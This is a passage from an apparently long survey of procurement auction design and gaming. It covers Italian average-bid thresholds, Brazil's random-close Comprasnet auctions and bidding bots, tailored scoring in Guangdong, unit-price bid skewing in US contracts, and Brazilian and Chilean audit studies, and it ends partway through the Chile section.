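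Under pressure from the EU, Italy let all buyers choose between the two rules from 2006, and banned the average-bid rule for works above €1 million from late 2008. Discounts rose from about 16% to 36% among administrations that had to switch, but contracts also took much longer to award. Small administrations complained that they lacked the engineers to check bids, which the law required them to do with their own staff. Milan feared delays to construction for its 2015 World Expo. In May 2011 the government again allowed the average-bid rule for contracts up to €5 million, and bids again showed patterns that suggest coordination.

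Decarolis proposes that regional or county offices check bids for many small buyers. Outside Italy, Colombia, the Japanese prefecture of Nagano and the Chinese province of Guangdong moved towards average-bid rules in the 2000s, while Taiwan and Peru moved away from them.

### Drawing the formula at random

Italy's 2016 procurement code kept the average but tried to make it unpredictable by using a draw to choose among five methods for calculating the threshold. The national builders' association, ANCE, had long proposed something similar as an "anti-rigging method", according to its *Codice appalti il calcolo della soglia di anomalia* (2016).

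Randomisation usually costs the buyer some good bids. Here that cost was small, because the average rule already had little to do with which firm was cheapest. The benefit is less certain, because a group's extreme bids can move several averages at once. In the example with 43 independent firms, the group placed one bid at 18.1% and six at 56%. Suppose the buyer draws one of these thresholds after the bids are in:

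| Threshold drawn | Value | Does the group win at 18.1%? |
|---|---|---|
| Second mean | 56% | Yes |
| First mean | about 18.5% | Yes |
| Plain average of all 50 bids | about 22.1% | Yes |
| Plain average, reduced by a fifth | about 17.7% | No |

The draw stops this group only if it includes a formula that puts the threshold below the group's own bid. A larger group could keep a spare bid for that case.

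Testing whether the draw reduced rigging would require comparing bids from before and after 2016, much as Decarolis did for Turin. In *Il sistema anti turbativa negli appalti pubblici*, Grosso, Prizzon and Rebaudengo recalculate two tenders under every method in the code. This shows how the choice of formula affects a fixed set of bids. But firms that know about the draw would probably bid differently, since Conley and Decarolis report that bidding shifted markedly when local administrations changed details such as how many bids to trim.

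The draw did not last in that form. In 2019 the law prescribed a single formula for tenders with 15 or more bids, still with the stated aim that bidders should not be able to predict the threshold, as Ciaravola and Giambruno, in *Soglia di anomalia*, quote it. Chance now came from decimal digits. In a tender by the province of Ancona, described in ANCE Enna's *Appalti pubblici e calcolo dell'anomalia* (2020), the calculation was:

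threshold = 25.470% + 1.085% − 0.195% = 26.36%

The first figure is the trimmed mean, and the second is the average amount by which the discounts above that mean exceeded it. Their sum is the old second mean. The third figure is a correction equal to 18% of the second figure, where 18 is the product of the first two decimal digits of the sum of the discounts. Nobody can know those digits without knowing the other bids.

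This makes it hard to aim just below the threshold, but it does little against supporting bids. The correction is at most 81% of the second figure, because the largest product of two digits is 9 × 9. In the example with six bids at 56%, even the largest correction leaves the threshold at about 25.6%, and the group still wins with 18.1%.

It also made awards depend on trivial differences. The consultants Bosetti & Gatti (2019) warned that rounding a bid by a hundredth or even a thousandth of a point could change the threshold and the winner. Bids were often close enough for this to matter. The Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, heard a case about a 2016 tender run under the older rule. The threshold was 30.122%, and the three best discounts below it were 30.111%, 30.102% and 30.087%. On a €1 million contract, the first two bids would have differed by €90.

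The 2023 code brought back a draw but made it optional. *Calcolo dell'anomalia*, a guide from Emilia-Romagna's regional purchasing agency, Intercent-ER, explains that a buyer can choose one of three methods (A, B or C) when it sets up the tender, or draw one after the bids are in and before it opens the administrative envelopes. A buyer that announces its method in advance loses the protection of the draw.

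Method C cannot be part of the draw, because the buyer has to enter a reference discount beforehand. The buyer takes this discount from a table of past winning discounts, which Bosetti & Gatti reproduce. For roadworks between €150,000 and €1 million, for example, the median is 21.88% and the 90th percentile is 35.473%. The table leaves out contracts that ended with cost increases above 25% or delays above 200%, and buyers are advised to pick a lower percentile if they worry more about performance than price. The buyer then adds up the digits of the sum of the discounts, and raises the reference discount by an adjustment if the result is odd or lowers it if the result is even.

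Because the reference discount comes from past contracts, supporting bids cannot move it. That removes the main weakness of the old rule, though a firm with two bids could still prepare one for an odd result and one for an even one. Bidders may also get close to the threshold by other means, or by luck. In 2024 the national anti-corruption authority, ANAC, dealt with a complaint about a method C tender in which the winner's discount exactly equalled the threshold.

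Some tenders also still use an average of the current bids. A defence ministry tender of April 2026 used method A, which again excludes the highest and lowest tenth of the bids, according to the Ministero della Difesa's *Allegato VRO 38 del 13.04.2026* (2026). The highest discount among the 80 valid bids was 52%, 13 percentage points above the next, but the trimming removed the eight highest. Under the original rule's arithmetic, a group would have needed ten bids to control the threshold, and the larger Turin cartels had more than ten members.

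## Auction records from Brazil, where closing times were random and bots could bid

Italy used a draw to make its winning threshold unpredictable, whereas Brazil awarded the contract to the lowest bidder but randomized the closing time. On Comprasnet, the federal government's purchasing platform, firms publicly undercut one another until the software ended the auction without warning. The random close was meant to prevent last-second bids, but it also made winning depend on how fast a firm could respond, and some firms began using bots to bid.

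### How a Comprasnet auction ended

Brazil's federal agencies use these auctions to buy off-the-shelf goods and most services, but not construction. In 2018 the auctions accounted for R$19.3 billion, or 95% of the agencies' competitive purchases of such goods and services, according to *Auction Length and Prices* (Oliveira, Fabregas and Fazekas, 2019).

Firms first submitted opening prices. Once the session began, they could see the lowest bid and cut their own prices as often as they liked. The official in charge then announced when the final phase would start. The software chose a random length for that phase, up to 30 minutes with every length equally likely, and kept it secret. The firm with the lowest price at the end won, and the buyer checked its documents only after that.

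*Public Procurement Auctions in Brazil* (Szerman, 2012) gives two reasons for the random ending. It was meant to prevent officials from telling a favoured firm the closing time, and to stop sniping, which is bidding so late that nobody can respond, as many people do on eBay.

Firms still waited until late in the auction to place most of their bids. In a chapter written with Can Celiktemur, Szerman examined 65,593 auctions from 2004 to 2006. The final phase took up 19% of the average auction but drew 70% of the bids. The median price cut was just 0.05% of the reserve price.

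Their model shows how waiting can amount to tacit collusion. If one firm makes a large cut early, its rival cuts its price too and both lose profit. If both wait until the last moment, one bid may not arrive, and the other firm wins at a high price. A random ending makes waiting riskier, because the firm that is behind loses if the auction stops early. In one of their examples, firms can keep waiting if the chance of an early end is 4%, but the same condition implies that they cannot once it exceeds about 5%. The model describes a sale in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so it fits Comprasnet only loosely.

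Celiktemur and Szerman also suggest that a random ending raises prices for a given set of bidders, because it can cut off firms that would have bid lower. But it also gives weaker firms a better chance, which may attract more of them and offset the increase, though they did not test this.

From September 2006 to September 2010, the software set closing times by a different rule from the one bidders knew. It drew a time of between five and 30 minutes, added up to two minutes for every bid and capped the total at 30, so many auctions ended after 28 or 29 minutes. The developers had changed the rule after losing bidders complained that they had too little time, but they told neither the bidders nor the officials running the auctions. Bidders could not check the draw themselves, so they had to trust the developers.

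### Why a program is usually ahead

If an auction is equally likely to close at any moment of its final phase, a firm's chance of winning equals the share of that phase it spends in the lead. Suppose a person needs 19 seconds to notice a rival's bid, choose a price and type it, while a program needs one second. The program undercuts the person by one real and takes the lead. The person bids lower 19 seconds later, and the program retakes the lead one second after that. The program leads for 19 of every 20 seconds, so it has a 95% chance of winning.

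Oliveira and colleagues cite a general formula from a 2010 paper by Malaga and colleagues. If bidders A and B keep answering each other,

chance that B wins = A's reaction time ÷ (A's reaction time + B's reaction time)

A person who reacts in nine seconds has only a 10% chance of beating the bidding program. Bigger price cuts do not help unless they go below the lowest price the program's owner will accept. Two equally fast programs each have an even chance of winning, and the price falls quickly as they undercut each other.

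Jezini Netto (2015), in *Uso de robôs nos pregões eletrônicos*, reproduces the bid log of a real auction from around 2011 that looked much like this example. Over six and a half minutes, firm A made 16 bids and firm B answered every one, usually within about a second. A took between ten seconds and almost a minute to respond. In total, A led for about 17 seconds and B for about six minutes, and B won at R$1,633,990.49.

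The price fell by about R$66,000 during those minutes, almost entirely because A kept lowering its bid. B never went more than R$10 below a rival's bid, and its undercuts totaled less than R$100.

Malaga and colleagues recommended random closing partly because they thought typing speed should not decide an auction. Menegatti and Lucinda (2024) point out in *Restrições a robôs em pregões eletrônicos* that the researchers who proposed it do not seem to have foreseen that it would encourage firms to automate their bids.

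### What the audit court ordered

Bidders complained to the federal audit court about rivals who replied faster than any person could. The platform already tried to prevent this by requiring a firm to copy distorted letters if it bid again within six seconds. The court found in 2010 that programs could read the letters too, according to *Mineração de dados abertos* (Souto, 2019). It gave the ministry in charge of the platform 90 days to find a way to treat bidders equally.

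In 2011, after examining the auction between A and B, the court ruled that bidding programs gave their users an advantage that violated the legal principle of equal treatment, and it ordered the ministry to act quickly. It also expected limits on programs to help the buyer get a better price, because a firm that could no longer count on winning by a few reais would have to make a better offer.

The ministry preferred a sealed final bid after the random close, but its lawyers found no legal basis for one (Heckert 2015, *Uso de robôs em pregões eletrônicos*), so it introduced minimum intervals between bids instead. From January 2012, a firm had to wait 20 seconds between its own bids, and from January 2014, all bidders also had to wait three seconds before beating the leading bid.

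The 20-second rule changes nothing in the example above, because both bidders already bid only once every 20 seconds. It can even hurt a faster person. If someone reacts in nine seconds and the program outbids them after one second, they now have to wait out the rest of the 20 seconds, so they lead for only one second in every 20. The three-second rule helps more reliably. It gives the person with the 19-second reaction time the lead for three of every 22 seconds, which raises their chance of winning from 5% to 14%.

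A bill introduced in 2011 would have banned bidding programs and suspended their users from public contracts for two years. Jezini Netto, who worked at the audit court, asked how anyone could prove that a bidder was not human.

### Coffee prices before and after the limits

Menegatti and Lucinda tested the effect of the intervals on purchases of ground coffee, a simple product that many public bodies buy. They collected data on more than 4,800 auctions held between March 2011 and December 2015, some on Comprasnet and the rest on the state of São Paulo's own platform, which had no such intervals. If prices on the two platforms would otherwise have moved together, any gap that opened after a rule change is the effect of the rule.

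Menegatti and Lucinda found no clear effect from the 20-second rule. Once the three-second rule was also in force, federal buyers paid about 16.5% more for coffee than they would have without the rules, an extra R$7.5 million over two years. The court had expected the opposite. Their explanation is that slower replies make the auction more likely to stop while a firm is still willing to cut its price.

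However, the 16.5% estimate compares a period with both the 20-second and three-second rules to a period with neither. Subtracting their estimate for the 20-second rule leaves about 10% for the three-second rule. The result also depends on controlling for which office was buying, as the simplest comparison shows a fall in prices. When they allow each platform its own price trend, the estimate drops to about 4% and is far from statistically significant. They argue that this check may remove some of the real effect. That is possible, but the remaining evidence that the rule raised prices is weak.

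They also estimate that the rules brought in more bidders, perhaps because firms without bots thought they had a chance again. That effect also disappears once they allow for separate trends.

### What a longer auction would save

The random draw also created a natural experiment. Because the length of the final phase was unrelated to the product or the bidders, Oliveira and colleagues could compare long and short auctions directly. They had data on 112 million bids for about 900,000 purchased items from 2015 to 2017. Their main estimate uses about 334,000 of these items and controls for quantity, product market, ministry, location and year.

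An extra ten minutes in the final phase lowered the price by about 6%. Nearly half of the auctions with a final phase of 100 seconds or less received no bids during that phase, compared with 19% of those with a final phase of at least 500 seconds. Celiktemur and Szerman had found a much smaller effect in the older auctions, where the first ten minutes lowered the winning price by less than 2% of the reserve price.

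Oliveira and colleagues then estimated what other closing rules would save:

| Change to the random phase | Price saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the average length by 7.5 minutes | 2.8% | R$540 million |
| Raise the minimum length by 7.5 minutes | 0.6% | R$116 million |
| Use the maximum length if there are 15 or more bidders | 2.6% | R$500 million |
| Use the maximum length after an unusually large cut in the last three minutes | 1.1% | R$210 million |

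These figures assume that firms would bid as they did before. But firms already save their bids for the final phase, and if they knew it would last longer, they could wait longer. Under the last option, a firm that wanted the auction to end soon could avoid large cuts. The case for the 15-bidder rule is also uncertain. According to the paper's introduction, extra time hardly matters when there are many bidders, but its results show a larger benefit with more of them.

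The study also found that large price cuts did more to lower the final price than frequent ones, and concluded that bots did not help buyers get the lowest price. This need not contradict the coffee study, because a single program bidding against people wins by tiny undercuts, as B did, whereas several programs bidding against each other can push the price down to their owners' limits. Neither study had data showing which bids came from programs.

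### The rules that replaced it

Random closing in this form lasted until October 2019. Decree 10.024 of that year let buyers choose between two other methods, and 2022 rules under a new procurement law kept both. In the open method, bidding lasts ten minutes, and any bid in the last two minutes extends it by another two. Rivals always have time to answer, so a bot gains little from its speed.

The other method keeps some randomness. Firms bid openly for 15 minutes and then for a random period of up to ten more. The lowest bidder and any firm within 10% of its price can then make one sealed final bid. A person who is a few reais behind when the open stage ends can therefore still win. This is close to the solution that the ministry's lawyers blocked in 2011.

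### Winning in order to fail the check

Changing the closing rule does not prevent a scheme that exploits the checks made after the auction. Suppose an honest firm can do a job for 85 and has bid 100, while a dishonest firm can do it for 80 and has bid 98. Normally they would keep lowering their bids until the dishonest firm won at just under 85.

Instead, its accomplice, a decoy bidder, drops to 60. The honest firm would lose money at that price, so it stops bidding. After the auction closes, the buyer asks for the decoy's documents, rejects it for failing to provide a valid certificate, and moves on to the next-lowest bid, the dishonest firm's 98. Unlike a decoy in a ratio formula, which changes other firms' points, this one makes a rival give up.

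The honest firm could defend itself by competing for second place, because Comprasnet accepted a bid above the current lowest as long as it was below the firm's own previous bid. But a firm that does not suspect a decoy has little reason to keep cutting its price for a contract it thinks it has lost.

Two features that made the auctions quick and cheap also made this scheme easier. Checking only the winner's documents saves a great deal of work, and half of the auctions between 2014 and 2016 took no more than 11 days. Bidders also did not have to post a bond, so a decoy had no deposit to lose. Heckert lists a ban of up to five years for a winner that fails to deliver its documents or stand by its bid, but a shill has little to fear from that.

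Souto's dissertation describes a similar fraud, in which one bidder uses several names, scares off rivals with extreme bids and then withdraws those bids. Souto counts it among the most common frauds in Brazilian online auctions, but gives no figures. Szerman, reviewing the first decade of Comprasnet, described reports of collusion or corruption in its auctions as "at best, anecdotal". That could mean such schemes were rare or that nobody was detecting them.

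In March 2017, police and federal auditors moved against a group suspected of fixing prices and using bidding programs. The group had taken in R$60 million between 2011 and 2015, and the authorities estimated the public loss at R$25 million.

At least one researcher, Souto, has tried to detect bidding bots. Souto analysed the agriculture ministry's auctions from 2017, when both minimum intervals applied, and flagged 1.99% of bidders as suspected bot users. The best indicator was an unusually high number of bids. The flagged firms had an advantage of more than 5% in winning the items they competed for. But a person who badly wants a contract also bids often, and Souto had no confirmed cases to check the method against.

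None of these studies searched for the decoy scheme itself. Researchers could start with firms that repeatedly bid lowest and then fail the document check, and see whether the same runner-up keeps getting the contract.

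## Contract records that reveal tailored quality scores and skewed unit prices

The Italian and Brazilian bidders looked for weaknesses in existing rules, but a firm with a friend in the buying office can have the rules written to favor it. The official bases the scoring criteria on attributes that only this firm has, publishes them as the law requires, and leaves independent experts to award the points. *Rigging the Scores* (Chen, 2025), a World Bank working paper, estimates that 65% of open scoring auctions in one Chinese province were rigged this way. The study's *Reproducibility package for Rigging The Scores* (2025) identifies the province as Guangdong.

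### Three bidders, one contender

The data cover more than 300,000 procurement projects from 2006 to January 2021 (Chen 2024, an earlier draft). Under Chinese law an open auction needs at least three qualified bidders. A panel of five or more randomly chosen experts scores quality, and the ratio formula sets the price points.

About 61% of the auctions had exactly three bidders, and only 4% had more than seven. In US federal data excluding defence contracts, more than 20% had over seven bidders.

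A purchase of organic fertiliser in 2013, worth about 5 million yuan, shows what a rigged auction looks like in the records:

| Firm | Quality points (of 70) | Price points (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68.4 | 29.9 | 98.3 |
| B | 21.2 | 30.0 | 51.2 |
| C | 17.2 | 29.5 | 46.7 |

The three bidders' prices were within 2% of each other, but bidder A got more than three times as many quality points as bidder B. A's quality points alone exceeded B's total score, so A would have won at any price within the budget. The official who ran the auction later confessed to manipulating the scoring rules and went to prison for seven years. A admitted promising a 5% kickback.

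Large gaps between winning and losing scores were common. In auctions with three bidders, few losing scores came close to the winning one. Close results were more common with four or more bidders, though Chen also found a four-bidder auction in which the winner scored 98 and nobody else scored above 63.

### The highest score a firm could afford

A large gap may just mean one firm is much better than the others. Chen therefore tests whether a firm facing real competition would have had any reason to score so high. The test builds on Che's scoring model and uses the pseudotype, the highest total score a firm could offer without losing money.

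Extra points cost a firm money, because it must cut its price or improve its quality to earn them. In the model, a firm therefore aims for the score it expects its strongest rival could just afford, assuming that rival is weaker than itself. A winner that scores far above its rivals' limits has given up profit unnecessarily, unless the extra points were free.

The records show scores but not pseudotypes. Chen infers each one from the scores in similar auctions:

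pseudotype = score + G ÷ ((n − 1) × g)

In this formula, n is the number of bidders, G is the share of scores at or below the firm's score, and g is the density of scores at that point. If scores in three-bidder auctions are spread evenly between 50 and 80, a bid that scores 74 has G = 0.8 and g = 1/30. The second term is then 12 points, so the firm could have offered a score of 86 without losing money. If its two rivals are weaker, their pseudotypes lie between 50 and 86, and the higher of the two is on average 74, the score the firm chose.

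In the fertiliser auction, the winning score was 98.3, so under competition the rivals' pseudotypes should average about 90.7. Those of rivals B and C averaged 53.9, and the test rejects the hypothesis of competition with a p-value of 0.002.

Chen argues that honest firms stay away when they see from the criteria that they cannot get the points. The favoured firm then needs decoy bidders to make up the required three. The decoys put little work into their bids, and the favoured firm can charge close to the full budget. Across all the auctions, the winning price averaged 97% of the budget.

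### How solid is the 65%?

Chen estimates the share of rigged auctions in two ways. The first is to estimate, within groups of similar auctions, how many have a winning score above the strongest rival's pseudotype. The second is to test each auction separately, with a threshold that can be more or less strict.

| Method | All auctions | Three bidders | Four bidders | Five bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
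| Groups of auctions | 61% | 71% | 46% | 27% |
| Each auction, 10% threshold | 65% | 70% | 51% | 48% |
| Same, corrected for false alarms | 57% | 62% | 43% | 38% |
| Each auction, 5% threshold, corrected | 45% | 50% | 34% | 27% |

The headline figure comes from the most lenient of four versions. Even the strictest flags almost half of the auctions, but all four depend on the same model, which assumes that firms are indifferent to risk, know how many rivals they have, and draw their costs independently from the same distribution. Chen reports that allowing for some differences between firms changes the results little. Still, a market with one specialist and two weak generalists could produce the same scores without any bribe.

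The method is also circular, because rigged auctions distort the scores that Chen uses to calculate the pseudotypes. Chen therefore removes the auctions that fail the test, recalculates, and repeats. In simulations, this procedure classified about 90% of auctions correctly, but the simulated rigging followed the pattern that the test is designed to detect.

A cartel could create large gaps without help from an official. Chen considers this unlikely because the same firms seldom met, with 86% of pairs taking part in the same tender no more than twice. Conley and Decarolis's entry test, which flagged all eight Turin cartels, flagged only 7.6% of groups in Chen's data. This is good evidence against stable cartels but weaker evidence against one-off arrangements, and Chen's own explanation requires decoys who agree to lose.

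The best support comes from Chen, who gave 500 randomly chosen tender files to five experienced evaluators and asked them to mark unnecessary requirements. The evaluators did not see the bids or know who had bid or won. In a 2021 purchase of security cameras, one evaluator noticed that the tender required a high-level information security certificate that the job did not need, and test reports that only one manufacturer could supply. The evaluator predicted that the manufacturer's only authorised local dealer would win, which closely matched the result. The winner scored 97 and the runner-up 67.

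The experts found suspicious criteria in 91% of the auctions that the statistical test had flagged, but in only 38% of the 151 auctions it had cleared. The 91% is less impressive on its own, because they found such criteria in 75% of all the files. The difference between flagged and cleared auctions shows that the test does pick up something visible in the documents. But a careless official may also have introduced an unnecessary requirement by copying an old tender.

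### Honest scoring of a rigged rule

Every step after publication can be honest. In the fertiliser auction, A met the criteria, so a panel that applied them correctly had to give A the points, and a computer that applied them without error would also have chosen A. *An Empirical Study of Scoring Auctions and Quality Manipulation Corruption* (2021) looks for bribery of scorers in Chinese server-room contracts. Selecting scorers at random makes such bribery harder but does nothing about the criteria.

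Ordinary audits seldom help either. Officials told Chen that auditors check budgets and procedures and lack the industry knowledge to recognise a tailored criterion. Auditors also look more often at contracts awarded without an open auction, so holding one attracts less scrutiny. Three quarters after investigators targeted officials in a department, the share of its auctions that failed the test fell by about 6 percentage points. This drop came from investigations of senior officials and did not last.

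Giving price more weight reduces how much tailored criteria can affect the score. The law already requires price to count for at least 30% of the score for goods and 10% for construction and services, and many officials choose the minimum. But in Chen's simulations, raising the price weight by ten points lowered quality in honest auctions and brought no clear overall gain.

Chen proposes that anonymous experts read the tender documents before publication and remove unnecessary criteria. In the simulations, this cuts the winning price by about 14.5% and raises quality by 3.9%. Most of the price cut comes from making the favoured firm compete, and the rest comes from the assumption that each auction attracts two extra bidders. The proposal also depends on finding experts whom neither the official nor the firm can influence.

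### Two equal bids and two different bills

A rule written in good faith can also favour firms that notice a mistake in it that others miss. This happens in unit-price contracts, which are standard for American roads and bridges. The buyer estimates the quantity of each item needed, and firms bid a price per unit. The lowest total at the estimated quantities wins, but the buyer pays for the quantities actually used. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*, Massachusetts and about 40 other states buy this way.

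Suppose a town estimates that repairing a street will take 1,000 tonnes of asphalt and 1,000 square metres of paving. After inspecting the street, a firm correctly predicts that the job will take 1,200 tonnes and 800 square metres.

| | Town's estimate | Quantity used | Even bid | Skewed bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, per tonne | 1,000 | 1,200 | €100 | €130 |
| Paving, per square metre | 1,000 | 800 | €50 | €20 |
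| Total that decides the winner | | | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Final payment | | | €160,000 | €172,000 |

The two bids are tied in the auction, but the skewed one costs the town €12,000 more. For any two bids with the same total, the difference in the final payment is the sum over all items of

difference in unit price × (quantity used − quantity estimated)

which here is 30 × 200 + (−30) × (−200) = 12,000. If the firm has the errors the wrong way round, it loses €12,000 instead.

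Competition can return this gain to the buyer. If the even prices equal the firm's costs, the job costs the firm €160,000. By pricing asphalt at €120 and paving at €20, it can bid a total of €140,000 and still break even. If several firms know about the errors, they undercut each other towards that total, and the town pays about €160,000.

If only one firm knows, the contract may go to the wrong bidder. A firm whose costs are 5% higher could bid unit prices of about €126.67 and €20 and break even at €168,000. Its total bid of about €146,700 would beat an efficient firm that prices each item at cost. Luo and Takahashi (2025), in *Bidding for Contracts under Uncertain Demand*, model this problem and show that efficient and inefficient firms can both submit low bids by skewing.

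### Who gains from the buyer's mistakes

Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, could check bids against the timber that firms later cut. The Forest Service was selling, so the highest total bid won, and firms wanted to bid high on species whose volume it had overestimated. If the agency thinks a tract is half Douglas fir and half western hemlock, but a firm expects 60% fir, the firm can bid $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock. Its bid averages $100 on the official figures, but with the mix it expects, it would pay an average of only $90.

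The main sample contains 697 open-outcry auctions in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990. The official estimate of a species' share was wrong by more than five percentage points in 45% of them. Winners skewed in the profitable direction 58% of the time, and 65% of the time in a smaller sample of 63 sealed-bid auctions in California. They did better when the official error was larger, which suggests they had learned something from their own surveys. Skewing was still risky, because they often chose the wrong direction.

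Competing firms bid away most of the profit. When the official estimate was off by five more percentage points, the winning bid rose by about $3.22 per thousand board feet, a standard measure of timber. The government's revenue fell by only $0.76, a change not statistically different from zero. But firms spent money on surveys, about $3,800 for a typical tract by one company's estimate, partly to find the government's mistakes.

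Skewing was a minor expense in California's highway contracts, too. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that disruption and haggling over project changes account for 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. These costs are in addition to the cost of the extra work, and firms include them in their bids because they expect the plans to change.

An earlier draft, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), infers the cost of contract changes from how firms bid. If changes brought pure profit, a firm that expected an extra dollar from them would lower its bid by a dollar to win the job. For some kinds of changes, bids instead rose by about two dollars for each dollar expected. The draft also finds that skewed prices account for only a modest part of the gap between bids and construction costs. Better plans would therefore probably save California more than stricter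 rules on unit prices.

### Skewing as insurance

Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023) argue in *Scaling Auctions as Insurance* that firms also skew their bids to protect themselves. They draw on bridge maintenance contracts in Massachusetts, covering 440 projects according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023).

The firm in the earlier example, with costs of €100 per tonne of asphalt and €50 per square metre of paving, now knows that the job needs exactly 1,000 square metres of paving but either 800 or 1,200 tonnes of asphalt. If it adds 10% to both prices, it makes a profit of €13,000 or €17,000, depending on how much asphalt is needed. If it bids asphalt at cost and raises paving to €65, its total bid is still €165,000, but it makes €15,000 in both cases, and the town pays the same on average.

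A cautious firm prefers a guaranteed profit and may accept a slightly smaller one to win. If the town required the same markup on every item, the firm would face more risk and might raise its bid to cover that risk.

The Massachusetts bids fit this account. Firms charged more for items whose quantities later exceeded the estimate, and less for items whose quantities were hard to predict. A firm that did not care about risk would bid almost nothing on most items and put its price on the ones it expected to exceed the estimate by the most. Few bids were this skewed, although the state had never imposed a significant penalty for skewed bidding.

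The state could end the incentive to skew by paying for the estimated quantities whatever the firm ends up using. But the firm would then have to pay for any extra concrete itself. A September 2019 draft, Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2019), simulates this and other changes:

| Change | Average effect on state spending |
|---|---|
| Pay only for estimated quantities | +133% (median +85%) |
| Pay half on estimated and half on actual quantities | +6.8% (median +3.6%) |
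| Remove all uncertainty about quantities | −0.7% |
| Attract one more bidder | −8.7% |

The 133% figure depends heavily on how much firms dislike risk, and the model does not let them renegotiate when they face a loss. Bolotnyy and Vasserman argue that lawsuits and renegotiation would make fixed payments even more expensive. But a firm that expected the state to rescue it might bid lower. The figure is for fixed payments, and the table does not cover a milder rule that banned only extreme unit prices.

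The case for unit prices is weaker if the contractor can influence the quantities, because a firm that bid high on asphalt has a reason to use more of it. On Massachusetts bridges, a state manager on site must approve every change. The Boston area's transit authority has less control over quantities in its subway projects, and switched to fixed total prices in the mid-2000s. Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora (2024) find in *Optimal Scaling Auctions* that even the best unit-price auction beats a fixed price only when marginal costs are high enough.

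### What agencies do about unbalanced bids

American agencies call a heavily skewed bid "unbalanced", and many reserve the right to reject it. California's transport department uses this right. Bajari and colleagues report that 4% of the contracts in their data did not go to the lowest bidder, and that industry sources named unbalanced bids as the most likely reason. The department can also renegotiate a unit price if the quantity used differs from the estimate by 25% or more. The 20% asphalt overrun in the street example would fall below that limit.

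In 1993, the Forest Service began capping the price a firm could bid for each species. That price, as a multiple of the species' reserve price (the least the government would accept), could be at most twice the same multiple for the firm's whole bid. If both reserve prices were $50, the bid of $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock would still have been legal, since the cap on hemlock would have been $200. The cap stops only extreme bids, so it limits the risk firms take on by skewing but still lets them use what they know about a tract.

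Massachusetts also has the right to reject heavily skewed bids, but has never managed to enforce it. Most bids meet the condition for rejection, so strict enforcement would disqualify most of the bidders. In a few cases the state has cancelled a suspicious auction, revised the specification and started again, with the same firms free to bid. In 2017 it proposed a minimum price for every item, but dropped the plan after bidders protested.

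## Studies of audits and automated red flags

A rule against skewed bids achieves little if nobody enforces it, as in Massachusetts. Brazil offers unusually good evidence on the effects of enforcement because its federal comptroller has used a public lottery since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit. The auditors check how each chosen municipality has spent federal money, including on public contracts.

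### Brazil's audit lottery

The comptroller's office (CGU) usually draws 60 municipalities at a time. A team of auditors then spends a week or two in each, checking accounts and inspecting building works. Their report goes online and to prosecutors.

By February 2015, CGU had carried out 2,241 of these audits in 1,949 municipalities, visiting some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared towns that had been audited before with towns being audited for the first time. Because towns were assigned to the two groups at random, the difference between them should be the effect of the earlier audit.

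Towns with a past audit had about 8% less corruption. A past audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. In the model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, mayors' fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption. News of audits also spread between towns, and in those with local media, corruption fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbouring town that CGU audited.

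Towns in both groups knew that the lottery could pick them next, so the 8% measures only the added effect of going through an audit, not the value of the whole programme. Auditors also count only the corruption they find, so a mayor who had learned to hide it would look cleaner. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for this explanation.

Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested the effect of the threat of an audit. In May 2009, CGU randomly selected 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the municipalities a year later. These municipalities faced a 25% risk of an audit, compared with about 5% in the rest of Brazil. If audits caught all cheating, the fine needed to deter it would be 19 times the gain at a 5% risk and three times the gain at a 25% risk.

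When the year was up, the auditors' findings in 30 of the warned towns differed sharply from those in 90 others:

| Measure of corruption in procurement | Towns at normal risk | Effect of the higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of audited money involved | 18% | −10 points |
| Share of purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | −15 points |
| Same, where officials restricted competition | 37% | −19 points |
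| Same, in open auctions | 20% | Small, not significant |

Corruption here means sham tenders, steering a contract to a favoured firm, paying more than the winning bid, or splitting a purchase to avoid a competitive procedure. The effect on purchases could plausibly be between 5 and 25 points. The money figures overstate losses because, where auditors gave no amount, Zamboni and Litschig counted all the money covered by that inspection. They estimate that about 40% of the money involved was wasted or stolen.

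The same warning had no measurable effect on health services. In towns with and without the higher audit risk, about half of households said that community health workers visited less often than the required once a month. Zamboni and Litschig point out that procurement officials have to document every step and can go to prison for fraud. A health worker's absence is hard to prove and can lead at most to dismissal. A higher audit risk therefore seems to deter misconduct only where the job leaves records and the penalties are serious.

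Much corruption may remain even when an audit is certain. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment by Benjamin Olken on village road projects in Indonesia, where about 24% of reported spending was missing. When villages knew they would be audited, the missing share fell by only 8 percentage points.

### Officials or bidders?

The Brazilian studies provide more evidence about officials than about bidders. The lottery picks towns, not firms, and the warning letters went to mayors. A corrupt deal usually needs a firm as well, so fewer deals probably also mean less gaming by bidders. But an auditor in the town hall will find little evidence of a cartel that agrees on its prices and submits complete paperwork. That may help explain why the higher audit risk had no clear effect in open auctions. Another possible reason is that officials have less discretion to trade for bribes in those auctions.

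Corruption may also have shifted to purchases that towns made with their own revenue, which CGU does not check, or been postponed until the higher audit risk ended after a year. Zamboni and Litschig had no data on either.

Permanent staff may respond less to audits than mayors do. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that after an audit, Brazilian bureaucrats improved only their managerial practices in the short run. This improvement lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities.

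### Chile's checklist

In Chile, audits led officials to use fewer auctions and more direct contracts. The government had been urging officials to use auctions, and the national comptroller expected audits to reinforce this. Chilean public bodies can hold a scoring auction on a national online platform or sign a direct contract with a supplier of their choice. A direct contract requires a justification, such as an emergency.

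Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found the opposite in *Distortion by Audit*. In 2011 and 2012, the comptroller gave each public body a secret score for its size and importance. Among medium-risk bodies, those just above a cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below it, and the two groups were otherwise similar.

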